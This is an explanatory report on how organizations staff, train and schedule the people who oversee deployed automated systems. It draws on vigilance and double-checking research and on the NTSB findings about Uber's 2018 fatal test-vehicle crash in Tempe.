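# Staffing, training and qualifications of people who oversee deployed AI

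## What human overseers do and what must be decided about them

Organizations that run automated systems, from self-driving cars to software that removes posts from social networks, usually assign people to supervise them. An overseer is someone assigned to monitor the system, answer its requests or review its decisions, with the power to intervene. The deployer is the organization that uses the system and appoints the overseers. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight is deliberate. Somebody has to appoint the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organization, so a customer who happens to notice an error is not an overseer. The deployer must decide how many overseers it needs, what they must know and how much work each will carry.

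Oversight work varies so much that a staffing plan for one job may not suit another, even when both involve self-driving cars. When a company tests a self-driving car on public roads, it normally puts a safety driver in the driver's seat. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's testing rules, this person is expected to monitor the road, supervise the car and be able to take over immediately. Each car therefore needs its own safety driver for the whole trip, even though there is nothing to do for most of it. A remote assistant for driverless taxis works in an office, perhaps on another continent, and responds to requests from different cars. If a lane is blocked, for example, the assistant suggests a way round, which the car's software can accept or reject. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants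 do not continuously monitor any vehicle. Remote drivers, who steer or brake from a distance in real time, do a third kind of job, which California regulates separately.

### Four forms of oversight

Gaube and colleagues sort monitoring by whether it is continuous, scheduled, or triggered by an event. Splitting the event-triggered kind is useful for staffing because answering automated requests for input and responding to alarms make different demands on a person. The four resulting forms are continuous watching, answering automated requests, reviewing queued decisions, and responding to alarms. They differ in what reaches the person, how fast the person must act, and what happens if the person does nothing.

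*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes human roles by what happens if the person does nothing. A human is a gate if the process cannot produce its output without them, and a switch if the process runs by default and they can only stop or redirect it. A manager who must sign each loan before the bank pays it out is a gate. If the bank pays the loan unless the manager vetoes it within an hour, the manager is a switch.

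A safety driver who watches continuously sees the whole road and everything the car does, with nothing to mark the moment that matters. At road speed, the driver may have only a second or two to act. If the driver does nothing, the car carries on even if it is making a mistake, so the driver's role is to decide whether to intervene. Baum and Laux point out that a person who watches and rightly leaves the machine alone is still contributing, since they would have stopped a bad output. But the records of an uneventful trip can be identical whether the driver was attentive or daydreaming. Some actions are also too fast for any human watcher to correct. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking, where people can adjust the settings beforehand but cannot intervene in the moment.

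When overseers respond to requests, the software selects which cases they see. The person gets a question, some camera views and often a proposed plan to approve or replace. The answer is usually due within seconds or minutes, and a late answer should cause a delay but not a danger. Aurora operates driverless trucks, and Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers, the truck makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. How much this helps depends on whether there is a safe place to stop. The larger weakness is that a person who only answers requests never learns of a mistake that the software did not flag as doubtful.

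A reviewer of queued decisions receives a finished output, such as a software flag on a post or a computer-written report on a brain scan, along with the material behind it. The time allowed ranges from minutes to days and is largely up to the deployer. If the reviewer does nothing, the decision waits if release requires a sign-off and stands if it doesn't. Baum and Laux argue that elapsed time matters less than whether the reviewer can act before the decision takes effect. A radiologist who corrects a scan report before treatment can protect that patient. An audit of last month's reports comes too late for the patients in them, though it can improve next month's reports.

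Alarms reach a person only when a measurement crosses a limit, such as a trading loss or a lost radio link. The person then has to work out whether anything is wrong, and what it is, often within seconds or minutes. Doing nothing is harmless only if engineers have backed up the alarm with an automatic response. Otherwise, the fault continues until somebody acts. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Ryan McNamara of Waymo describes an automatic response to collisions. The alert should reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, but the car should pull over whether or not anyone confirms the crash.

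These are forms of work, not job titles, and one person may move between them within a minute. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) distinguishes a fleet manager, who watches many vehicles for abnormalities, from a remote operator, who handles one at a time. A fleet manager who takes over a vehicle becomes its remote operator. Most sectors mix the forms, though one usually dominates.

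| Sector | Main form | Other forms that occur |
|---|---|---|
| Test vehicles | Continuous watching | Responding to alarms |
| Driverless fleets | Answering requests | Responding to alarms; watching by fleet managers |
| Drones | Continuous watching of one aircraft | Requests and alarms, where one person supervises several |
| Content moderation | Reviewing queued decisions | Responding to alarms, such as a surge in user reports |
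| Algorithmic trading | Responding to alarms | Continuous watching of orders and positions |

### Number, expertise and workload

The number of people needed to watch AI systems depends on how many hours the systems operate. A company testing ten cars at once needs ten safety drivers on board, however rarely the cars make errors, so halving the error rate doesn't reduce staffing.

The number of responders needed depends on how often requests arrive and how long each one takes. Suppose 600 driverless cars are on the road, each sends one request every two hours, and each request takes two minutes. That makes 300 requests and 600 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep ten people busy on average. But requests bunch by chance, so ten people would not be enough. If the deployer wants no more than about one request in thirty to wait, the standard formula for waiting lines, which assumes that requests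 arrive independently, gives 17 people on duty. Meeting the same standard for 6,000 cars takes about 120 people, which is about seven times as many for ten times the cars.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that requests are independent, but a power cut or a flooded district can stop many cars in the same minute. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses queueing theory to estimate the size of a remote workforce, and warns that it would be far too small if vehicles everywhere needed a remote driver at once. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models operator pools for driverless taxis whose requests come in bursts. For a fleet of 1,000, even the largest bursts in the model required at most one operator per vehicle. That still saves far fewer operators than the calculation for independent requests suggests, and a smaller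 fleet with severe bursts might save none.

The number of reviewers a deployer needs depends first on the volume of decisions. Reviewing twelve thousand decisions a day at one minute each takes 200 hours of work. If a day's delay is acceptable, the deployer can spread those hours evenly, but if each decision must clear within ten minutes, it has to staff for the busiest part of the day. A shortage of reviewers causes a visible backlog at a gate but no visible symptom at a switch, where unreviewed decisions stand. For alarm responders, the deployer has to staff for the worst plausible hour and accept that most hours will be quiet.

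The expertise overseers need depends just as much on the form of oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is right, from oversight experts, who are trained to spot AI failures. A reviewer of scan reports has to be a domain expert, because correcting a diagnosis requires medical knowledge. A safety driver needs both driving skill and a sense of where the particular system tends to fail. Remote assistants can specialize. In California, a company may assign a request only to someone trained and certified for that type of request, so new recruits can handle the simple ones. An alarm responder needs the ability to diagnose a system under time pressure and permission to shut it down.

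*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work: causal power over the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. A well-trained reviewer who cannot reverse a decision lacks causal power, and more training will not provide it.

Workload is how much work each person carries and for how long. One measure is utilization, the share of an overseer's time on duty spent on tasks. In the example above, callers wait equally rarely with either pool, but the 17 assistants are busy 59 percent of the time and the 120 are busy 83 percent. Callers would wait a long time if the small pool were also busy 83 percent of the time. A deployer can reduce the workload by adding people or removing machines. Christopher Nalevanko of Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote to Markey that the company tracks utilization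 in real time and will put fewer robotaxis into service if necessary.

Utilization is a poor guide to monitoring work, because a person who is watching looks idle while being fully occupied. For this work, the deployer has to decide how long each watch lasts and how far apart the breaks are, because attention fails in well-known ways.

Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it has been reliable. For example, a driver whose navigation app has been right for years may stop reading road signs and follow the app into a closed street. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* applies the term when a person monitoring automation checks it less than they should and performance fails as a result. Requiring a failure seems too lenient for staffing purposes, since a deployer would want to know about the missing checks before one happens.

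The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare signals during a watch. A lifeguard at a calm pool, for example, is more likely to miss a struggling swimmer late in a long watch than at its start. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* traces the systematic study of such declines to Norman Mackworth's work on radar operators in the Second World War. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) distinguishes two possible causes. People may become worse at telling a signal from noise, or they may become more reluctant to report one. Rest might fix the first problem but not the second.

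Social loafing is the tendency of people to put in less effort when they share responsibility for a task. In a tug-of-war, for example, each person tends to pull less hard than they would alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, consider whether this also happens when the teammate is a robot. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* suggests that people may loaf when they think their contribution is unnecessary, and may loaf less when they believe someone is measuring it. A deployer therefore cannot assume that adding a second overseer doubles the monitoring effort, and experiments are needed to find out how much a second overseer adds.

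### Ratios, and people on duty

The supervision ratio is the number of machines per overseer on duty at a given moment. How high it can be depends on the task and the time allowed for it. A supermarket attendant who minds eight self-checkout tills works at a ratio of eight to one. The attendant can manage this comfortably if each till locks and flashes a light when it needs help, and the customer can wait a minute. The same attendant could not catch every unscanned item at all eight tills as it happens.

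Published figures for driverless cars need the same care. Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. This is not quite a supervision ratio, because the fleet includes cars that are parked or charging, and the 70 include a team that handles collisions and talks to the police. More importantly, the figure comes without a rate of requests. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. An assistant covering 43 cars has very little to do if each car sends one request a day, but would face more than two hours of work every hour if each sent one every ten minutes and an answer took 30 seconds.

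Keeping one person on duty around the clock requires several employees, because the post takes 168 hours a week. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts and alternate between four days a week and three, which averages 42 hours. One permanent post therefore needs four employees, before any allowance for breaks, holidays, illness or training. Shifts are shorter at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles. In the company's letter to Markey, Nicole DuPuis describes a typical shift from 9:45 in the morning to 6:00 in the evening, with 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work. At five such shifts a week, a round-the-clock post would take about five people.

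As an illustration, applying those two multiples to Waymo's 70 posts gives a staff of roughly 280 to 340 people. The fleet has 43 vehicles per assistant on duty, but would have about 9 to 11 per assistant employed. Comparing one company's on-duty ratio with another's employed ratio would therefore be badly misleading.

California's rules address both the number of people on a roster and the number available at a given time. The basic $3,600 fee for a permit to test with safety drivers covers up to 10 vehicles and a roster of up to 20 drivers, one of whom must be in the driver's seat of each car on the road. For remote assistants, a company must describe how it determines how many agents must be available to answer requests at a given time.

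## How well people watch reliable machines, alone and in pairs

Norman Mackworth's wartime research began with British radar observers who missed more and more signs of German submarines as a patrol went on, though they were thoroughly trained and had every reason to stay alert. He built a laboratory version of their task, the Clock Test, in which people watched a pointer step round a dial and reported its rare double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of such research for its relevance to tank crews, detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

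Many later experiments found the same decline. It was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it could begin within a few minutes. Soldiers who spent three hours on simulated sentry duty became slower to spot targets, and the researchers recommended watches of an hour or less. If the timings from the other experiments apply, even a one-hour watch is too long to avoid most of the decline.

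The decline does not appear everywhere. In several experiments from the 1960s, people spent hours watching complex displays with 6 to 36 signal sources, and their detection rate fell little or not at all, though it was far from perfect from the start. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) adds that the decline may be clear in a group's average but hard to see in an individual. A deployer that tests a watch length on two or three employees could easily miss it.

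Psychologists still disagree about the cause. People may become less sensitive to signals or more reluctant to report them. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, also discuss the possibility that people stop attending for stretches because they look away, daydream or doze. These explanations are hard to tell apart. Someone who grows reluctant to report should give fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct reports. But in many modern experiments, people give almost no false alarms to begin with, so only the correct reports can fall, and the usual formulas then show a loss of sensitivity that may not exist. Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses of sensitivity are artifacts of this problem, but think dismissing them all is unwarranted.

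A watcher who was daydreaming needs a break, but one who saw something odd and kept quiet may need to know that a false alarm won't count against them.

### Rare failures

Even a rested watcher misses a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent. When targets appear in a tenth of cases or fewer, untrained searchers can miss 40 percent of them or more, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and their targets are much rarer. In North American breast screening, for example, about three or four women in every thousand have cancer.

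This is a different problem from the one Mackworth studied. His signals vanished if nobody caught them, whereas *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray image stays on the screen until the searcher moves on. So rarity can make people miss errors whether they review queued decisions at their own pace or watch continuously. Frequent breaks may keep a reviewer alert, but the errors remain just as rare.

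A more reliable machine can lead to better results even if its overseer misses a larger share of its errors. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and its overseer misses 20 percent of them, so 20 get through. Engineers then cut the errors to 10. The overseer, who now rarely sees an error, misses 40 percent of them, so 4 get through, a fifth as many as before.

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports a similar trade-off in an experiment on automated decision aids. People responded correctly to 88.67 percent of events with an aid and 83.68 percent without one, but the aid also caused omission errors, in which people failed to respond to an event because the automation did not flag it. An overseer's miss rate is of little use for staffing decisions unless the deployer also knows how often the machine fails and how bad each failure is.

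### Breaks, feedback and test events

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or an interruption as brief as a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline. Telling people how well they were doing also worked. Urging them to pay special attention had no effect, which is a problem for any deployer whose main safeguard is a reminder to stay alert.

Even short breaks can help. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which one group watched without interruption and another stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes. The breaks markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. They took up roughly a tenth of the session, and on a real watch someone else would have to cover that time. But in *Sustaining student concentration* (2025), a classroom study of very short breaks, attention still declined in every group, starting after the first five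 minutes. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* (2026) treats the best way to structure breaks as an open question.

Rotation gives each watcher a break while someone else keeps watch. The timings above suggest handing over about every half hour, and perhaps sooner for a demanding display. Every post needs two people if the one off watch only rests, but the extra staffing cost is much smaller if that person can do other useful work, such as writing up incidents.

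Feedback may help even without rest. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) found that periodic feedback can lessen the decline in vigilance, by an amount that depends on the watcher's cognitive ability. One popular theory holds that attention draws on a limited mental resource that only rest restores, which implies that watchers who get feedback but no rest should still decline. In practice, a deployer can't tell watchers which failures they missed if nobody else noticed those failures either.

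Test events avoid this difficulty because the deployer knows where it put them. Many countries require airports to use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who detect the added threat learn at once that it was a test. Those whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied whether such tests also help people find real targets. Students searched screens of similar-looking shapes for a letter that was usually absent. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O, each present in a tenth of the ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed 50 test trials into 150 ordinary ones, the share of targets students found in the ordinary trials rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. Misses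 fell by about a quarter, but students had to complete a third more trials.

In another experiment, however, some students saw only one of the two letters in their test trials, and they became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had been tested on. A deployer that tests its overseers with one kind of failure should therefore not expect them to improve at catching a different kind, and the failure it most needs them to catch may be one that nobody has thought of.

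There are other reasons to be cautious about inserting test cases. In an earlier experiment, bursts of frequent targets raised false alarms along with detections, although Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms. In a breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Staging a failure on a public road is also harder than adding a test case to a queue of posts or scans.

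### The arithmetic of a second watcher

A second watcher can catch many of the failures the first one misses if their misses are independent. For example, if each person misses 20 percent of failures, both will miss the same failure 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. Engineers justify backup components by the same reasoning.

Unlike components, people know they have a backup, so they may relax. If each watcher then misses 35 percent, the pair misses 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12 percent, which is still better than the roughly 20 percent that one diligent person misses. The pair loses this advantage only when each watcher misses about 45 percent, because 0.45 × 0.45 is about 20 percent. To show that pairs are useless, an experiment therefore has to measure what the pair misses together, as well as whether each person slackens.

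*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) cites a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15 percent. Under that assumption, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

The assumption that two watchers' misses are independent is at least as doubtful as the assumption that their effort is constant. Two people watching through the same camera will both miss whatever it doesn't show, and two people with the same training may both mistake the same fault for normal behavior. Suppose that 10 percent of failures are invisible to everyone in the control room. A lone watcher who misses 20 percent of all failures misses those and one in nine of the rest. A second, equally good watcher will catch most of the visible failures that the first one missed but none of the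 invisible ones, so the pair will miss about 11 percent, nearly three times the 4 percent expected if their misses were independent.

| Each person misses | Pair misses if independent | Pair misses if 10% of failures are invisible to both |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 11% |
| 30% | 9% | 14% |
| 35% | 12% | 17% |
| 40% | 16% | 20% |
| 45% | 20% | 24% |

With this shared blind spot, a pair does no better than one diligent watcher once each member misses 40 percent of failures. More generally, if each person misses a share p of failures and r is the correlation between their misses, the pair misses p² + r × p(1 − p). When p is 20 percent, the pair misses 4 percent if r is 0 and 20 percent if r is 1, and the blind spot in the example corresponds to an r of about 0.44.

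How much people's misses overlap depends on how easy the target is to see. *Errors in visual search* found that misses are almost entirely random when targets are plain to see, and a second look helps most when misses are random. When targets were faint, more of the misses fell on the same targets every time. If a failure that is faint to one overseer is usually faint to the next, a second person will help least with faint failures, where help is most needed. A second camera angle might help more with those.

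### What pairs did in experiments

Researchers were comparing pairs with lone watchers by the early 1960s, and the results conflicted. *Vigilance and Target Detection* lists five experiments in which teams detected more signals than individuals, one in which they did no better and one in which they did worse. It concludes that the evidence is too mixed to justify strongly endorsing team monitoring.

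Later work at the Technical University of Berlin measured checking directly. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) gave people several tasks at once, including monitoring an automated process. Those who believed a crewmate was also monitoring the process checked it less often than those who believed they were alone, and ran a higher risk of omission errors. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found the same with 46 participants. They also told one group that the experimenters would track each person's monitoring and report it back to them afterwards, which made the drop in checking smaller. Neither experiment compared the combined result of a pair with that of one person, partly because people working alone checked nearly everything and left no room for improvement.

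Cymek, Jahn and Manzey set out to make that comparison. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, changed coolant and supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of 144 reaction chambers in turn. Participants could check a diagnosis by opening two raw readings. Some participants worked alone. The others learned that the person at the next workstation was supervising the same automation and that only the team's result would count. Movable walls separated the workstations, and nobody was allowed to talk.

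On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people in pairs checked 85 each. Together, two partners covered 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one of them had checked. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and the paper concludes that social loafing can fully offset the gain from a second person.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. Unchecked diagnoses fell from 32 to 19, about 40 percent, and an experiment of this size could easily fail to confirm a real improvement that large. Still, the pairs clearly lost some of the benefit of a second person because each member checked less. Two people checking independently, each as often as the lone participants, would have covered about 137 diagnoses, so the pairs achieved roughly half of the possible gain. Worryingly, the pairs' lead was clearest in the first eight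 minutes and then nearly disappeared, as people working alone checked more and people in pairs checked slightly less. The automation never failed during the session, so these figures measure how much people checked, not how many failures they caught.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments that included automation failures. Paired participants who expected only a team evaluation each found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair as a whole did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, each did about as well as someone working alone, and the pair outperformed one person.

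Pairing can still help when each partner finds 25 percent fewer failures than they would alone. If partners missed failures independently, such a pair would find more than a lone watcher unless the lone watcher found at least 89 percent. So either people working alone were already that good, or the partners tended to miss the same failures. Individual feedback addresses reduced effort, but it would not remove a blind spot that both partners share.

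In many workplaces, the second person checks after the first rather than at the same time. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had two people inspect the quality of chemical products in turn. When the first inspector made almost no errors, the second checked less over time and missed more of the remaining defects than someone who inspected alone. This is understandable, since most of those checks would have found nothing, but the second inspector was there to catch the defects the first had missed.

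The first inspector can also be a machine. In the 2023 robot experiment, Cymek and colleagues had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were right for three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, compared with 3.30 for people working after the robot. The evidence for a difference is fairly weak, because the reported test gives a p-value of 0.029 but a two-sided version would give about 0.07.

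Both groups seemed to work equally hard. The images were blurred except in a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where each person looked and for how long. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and spent about the same time on it. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those working after the robot looked at the defects without noticing them. They cite an earlier study of airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. A deployer that tracks its overseers' eyes or mouse movements may therefore learn little more than that they are looking.

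The team still did far better than people working alone, who missed about 20 percent of defects over the whole session. The robot had marked 91 of the 96 defects, and its human partner found about two thirds of the other five, so the team missed fewer than 2 percent. If the partner had stayed as alert as a lone inspector, the team would have missed about half as many, or fewer than 1 percent.

Both members of a crew may also trust automation too much. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals using automated aids. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to flag (omission errors) and to follow automated instructions that other information contradicted (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Mosier and colleagues (2001) also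 found no obvious advantage for crews. These results are for the crew as a whole, so they are stronger evidence against pairing than a drop in each person's effort would be. But Skitka and colleagues did not measure how much each person checked, so their experiment doesn't show whether crew members were loafing or making the same mistake.

Results for pairs are more encouraging, though mixed, when people search for rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task by Kunar and colleagues in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than single readers. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, two people searching together did no better than one.

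How partners work together may explain some of this disagreement. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to identify misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. This result can help deployers who have already decided to use double-checking choose how to organize it, but it doesn't show how much better either method is than a single careful person.

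### From the laboratory to a working shift

Nearly all of these experiments lasted less than two hours. Most used students who had just learned the task, worked with a partner they barely knew and faced no consequences if they missed something. A control-room operator may spend years with the same colleagues and machines. It isn't obvious which way these differences distort the results, because professionals have more to lose from a missed failure but have also had far longer to learn that failures almost never happen.

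The Berlin researchers expect the problem to be worse at work than in a laboratory, where people know they are being studied, which tends to discourage loafing. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the team predicts larger losses of motivation in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback, and Cymek calls for tests with skilled workers in their real jobs. She is also quoted in Pinker's newspaper column, *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, as saying that radiologists slack off when they know a colleague has already checked a mammogram. That would be evidence from real practice, but the column gives no figures. The 2025 rail experiment was a simulation, and the evidence for double-checking in high-risk industries remains thin.

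The laboratory designs also exclude some of what colleagues do for each other. When experimenters separate partners with a wall and forbid talking, neither can ask why an alarm has gone quiet or point out that the other looks exhausted. Such an experiment measures the value of having a second person watch, but leaves out the other help a deployer could get from hiring that person.

### What else a second person can do

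Two people can divide the work. In the chemical-plant experiment, the partners made about 169 full checks in total, and about 44 of these repeated a check the other had made. If they had split the 144 diagnoses evenly, they could have covered them all with 72 checks each, which is less work than they did. Dividing a search by type of target can also help. Menneer and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type than when one person looked for all of them. But when partners divide the work, nobody backs up the one who misses something. Dividing therefore works better for checks that are reliable as long as someone makes them, such as comparing two readings, than for judgments that a careful person often gets wrong.

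A second person can also provide relief. Partners who alternate half-hour watches each rest before their attention has fully declined, and either can cover the other's short breaks. The choice between taking turns and watching together depends on how much each partner slackens when they share a watch. In the worked example, adding a fully alert and independent partner cuts misses from 20 percent to 4, which is probably a greater benefit than staying fresh. If sharing the watch makes each partner miss 45 percent, watching together gains nothing, and taking turns is a better use of the two salaries.

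Someone in the next seat can also enforce attention by telling a colleague to stop when they pick up a phone or start to fall asleep. Uber gave up this safeguard when it removed the second operator from its test cars, some months before one of the cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. In an experiment by Klinger (1969), described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a companion improved a watcher's performance only if the companion could see how well the watcher was doing. Two people who sit side by side and watch separate screens may therefore get little of this benefit.

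Partners who are supposed to catch each other's errors should reach their own judgments before they confer. A deployer can hide the first reviewer's decision from the second, give them different camera views, or choose people with different training. Similarly, the EU's AI Act generally requires two people to verify a remote biometric identification separately. The drawback of hiding the decision is that the second reviewer has to repeat work that is usually correct.

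Individual feedback has the best experimental support of these measures, but it requires a score for each person, and real failures may be too rare to provide one. An overseer who sees two failures a year and catches both could be excellent or lucky. Fifty test events would give a much better estimate, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for someone who catches 80 percent of them. That is enough to identify a partner whose catch rate has fallen to 55 percent, but it would often miss one whose rate has fallen to 70 percent.

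## Safety drivers in test vehicles

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with one safety driver on board, whose phone was streaming a television show. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers how Uber had staffed its cars and trained and checked its drivers.

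The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At 1.2 seconds it determined that a collision was imminent, then delayed braking for a second, partly to let the driver take over. Uber's engineers had not designed it to brake hard if that could only make a crash less severe, and they had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Avoiding the crash therefore depended on the safety driver, who had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before impact.

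### From two people to one

When this driver joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and was ready to take over. The other, the event tagger, sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and logged anything unusual. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, the event tagger also called out road signs and kept in touch with the base.

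Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, after fitting the cars with a tablet that made logging simple enough for the driver. While the car was moving, drivers could log only events that took one or two touches. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more test vehicles. By the time of the crash, the Tempe site had 40 cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors. The operators worked in ten teams, so an average team of 25 could crew 12 cars in pairs, or 25 cars with one operator each.

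Uber required applicants to be at least 21, with one to three years of driving experience depending on their age. It accepted up to three minor traffic violations in the previous three years, but no major ones in that time and no serious ones, such as drunk driving, in the previous seven. Training took at least three weeks. Recruits studied company policy and the system's limitations, and practiced on a closed course with motorized dummies as pedestrians, including jaywalkers. After a written test and a driving test, they spent a week at their home base with a mentor.

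The driver in the crash had completed this training and had ridden the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB found that neither her experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor, so more training of the same kind would probably not have prevented the crash.

Shorter shifts would probably not have prevented it either, because the driver had been driving for only about 45 minutes and the show had been playing for 42 of them. Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving, with a compulsory break of 20 to 40 minutes after at most 4.5 hours and a recommended break every 2.5 hours. Those intervals are still far too long to prevent the decline in attention that laboratory studies find within half an hour.

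Better supervision would have been more likely to work. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Since most checks followed a report, the 18 cases are a poor measure of how common phone use was. Merging the two jobs also made reports less likely, because it removed the colleague in the passenger seat, who had been best placed to make them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of this driver before the crash.

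### What a second person might have prevented

The NTSB concluded that Uber's removal of the second operator took away a layer of safety and gave the remaining operator more to do. It described the second operator as someone who could spot a hazard and whose presence reminded the driver of the job. The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency among the contributing factors. It did not conclude that a second operator would have prevented the crash.

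The extra work of logging events probably played no part in the crash. The driver told investigators that she had been using the tablet just beforehand, but its records show that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash.

A passenger's best chance to help would have come much earlier, by noticing the phone and objecting to it, which takes no quick reactions and very little vigilance. The driver spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. A colleague beside her would have had 39 minutes on public roads to object, and she might never have started the show with someone watching.

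Spotting the pedestrian in time would have been much harder. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver would have had to brake fully within the next 1.9 seconds to stop short of her. In that time, a passenger would have had to see her and call out, and the driver would have had to look up and brake. Someone who saw her as soon as the software did would have had 3.5 seconds instead of 1.9, but the NTSB thought even an attentive driver might have missed her while rounding the curve. The event tagger also had a laptop to watch. A late warning could still have reduced the speed of the impact.

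The experiments on pairs do not establish how much a passenger would have helped, because many of them kept partners apart. Uber's records do not establish it either. The 18 phone violations come from a period when cars carried two people in some months and one in others, and the NTSB does not report how many of the violations occurred with a colleague in the car. It also does not break down Uber's other crashes by crew size. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and the remaining four are too few to compare one-person and two-person crews.

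Uber went back to two people per car when it resumed testing in December 2018. The person in the driver's seat now only had to watch the road and take over if necessary, while the passenger logged events and acted as a second monitor. Nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat, or more than two hours there without a break. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

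Uber also cut the top speed to 25 miles per hour, confined testing to a one-mile loop and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. Because Uber made all these changes at once, no one could tell from its later record how much the second person contributed. The braking may have mattered more. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and the braking system avoided a collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour.

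### California's rules for test drivers

California's April 2026 rules require a company to identify its test drivers to the state DMV, which issues each of them a permit. Drivers must have held a valid license for the previous three years, with no more than one point for certain violations and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone. They must not have been convicted of driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs in the previous ten years. The company must keep checking that its drivers are eligible and immediately remove any who are not.

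Companies design their own training and send the state an outline. The course must include behind-the-wheel instruction from an experienced driver on what the automated system can and can't do. It must also cover defensive driving, with practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The rules set no minimum number of hours.

The training must also match a driver's experience with that type of system to the system's technical maturity. This probably means that newcomers should start on well-tested software, while experienced drivers handle early versions, which fail more often and in stranger ways. But the rules provide no scale for either experience or maturity, so companies have a lot of discretion. Mature software can also be hard to supervise because its failures are rare.

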